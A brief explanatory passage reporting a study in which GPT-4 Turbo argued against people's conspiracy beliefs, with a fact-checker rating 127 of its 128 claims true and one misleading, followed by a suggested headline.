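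Researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue against participants' conspiracy theories. In example conversations on 11 common conspiracy topics, one professional fact-checker rated 127 of the model's 128 claims true, one misleading and none false. For a headline, this result could be shortened to "Fact-checker faults one of 128 chatbot claims".
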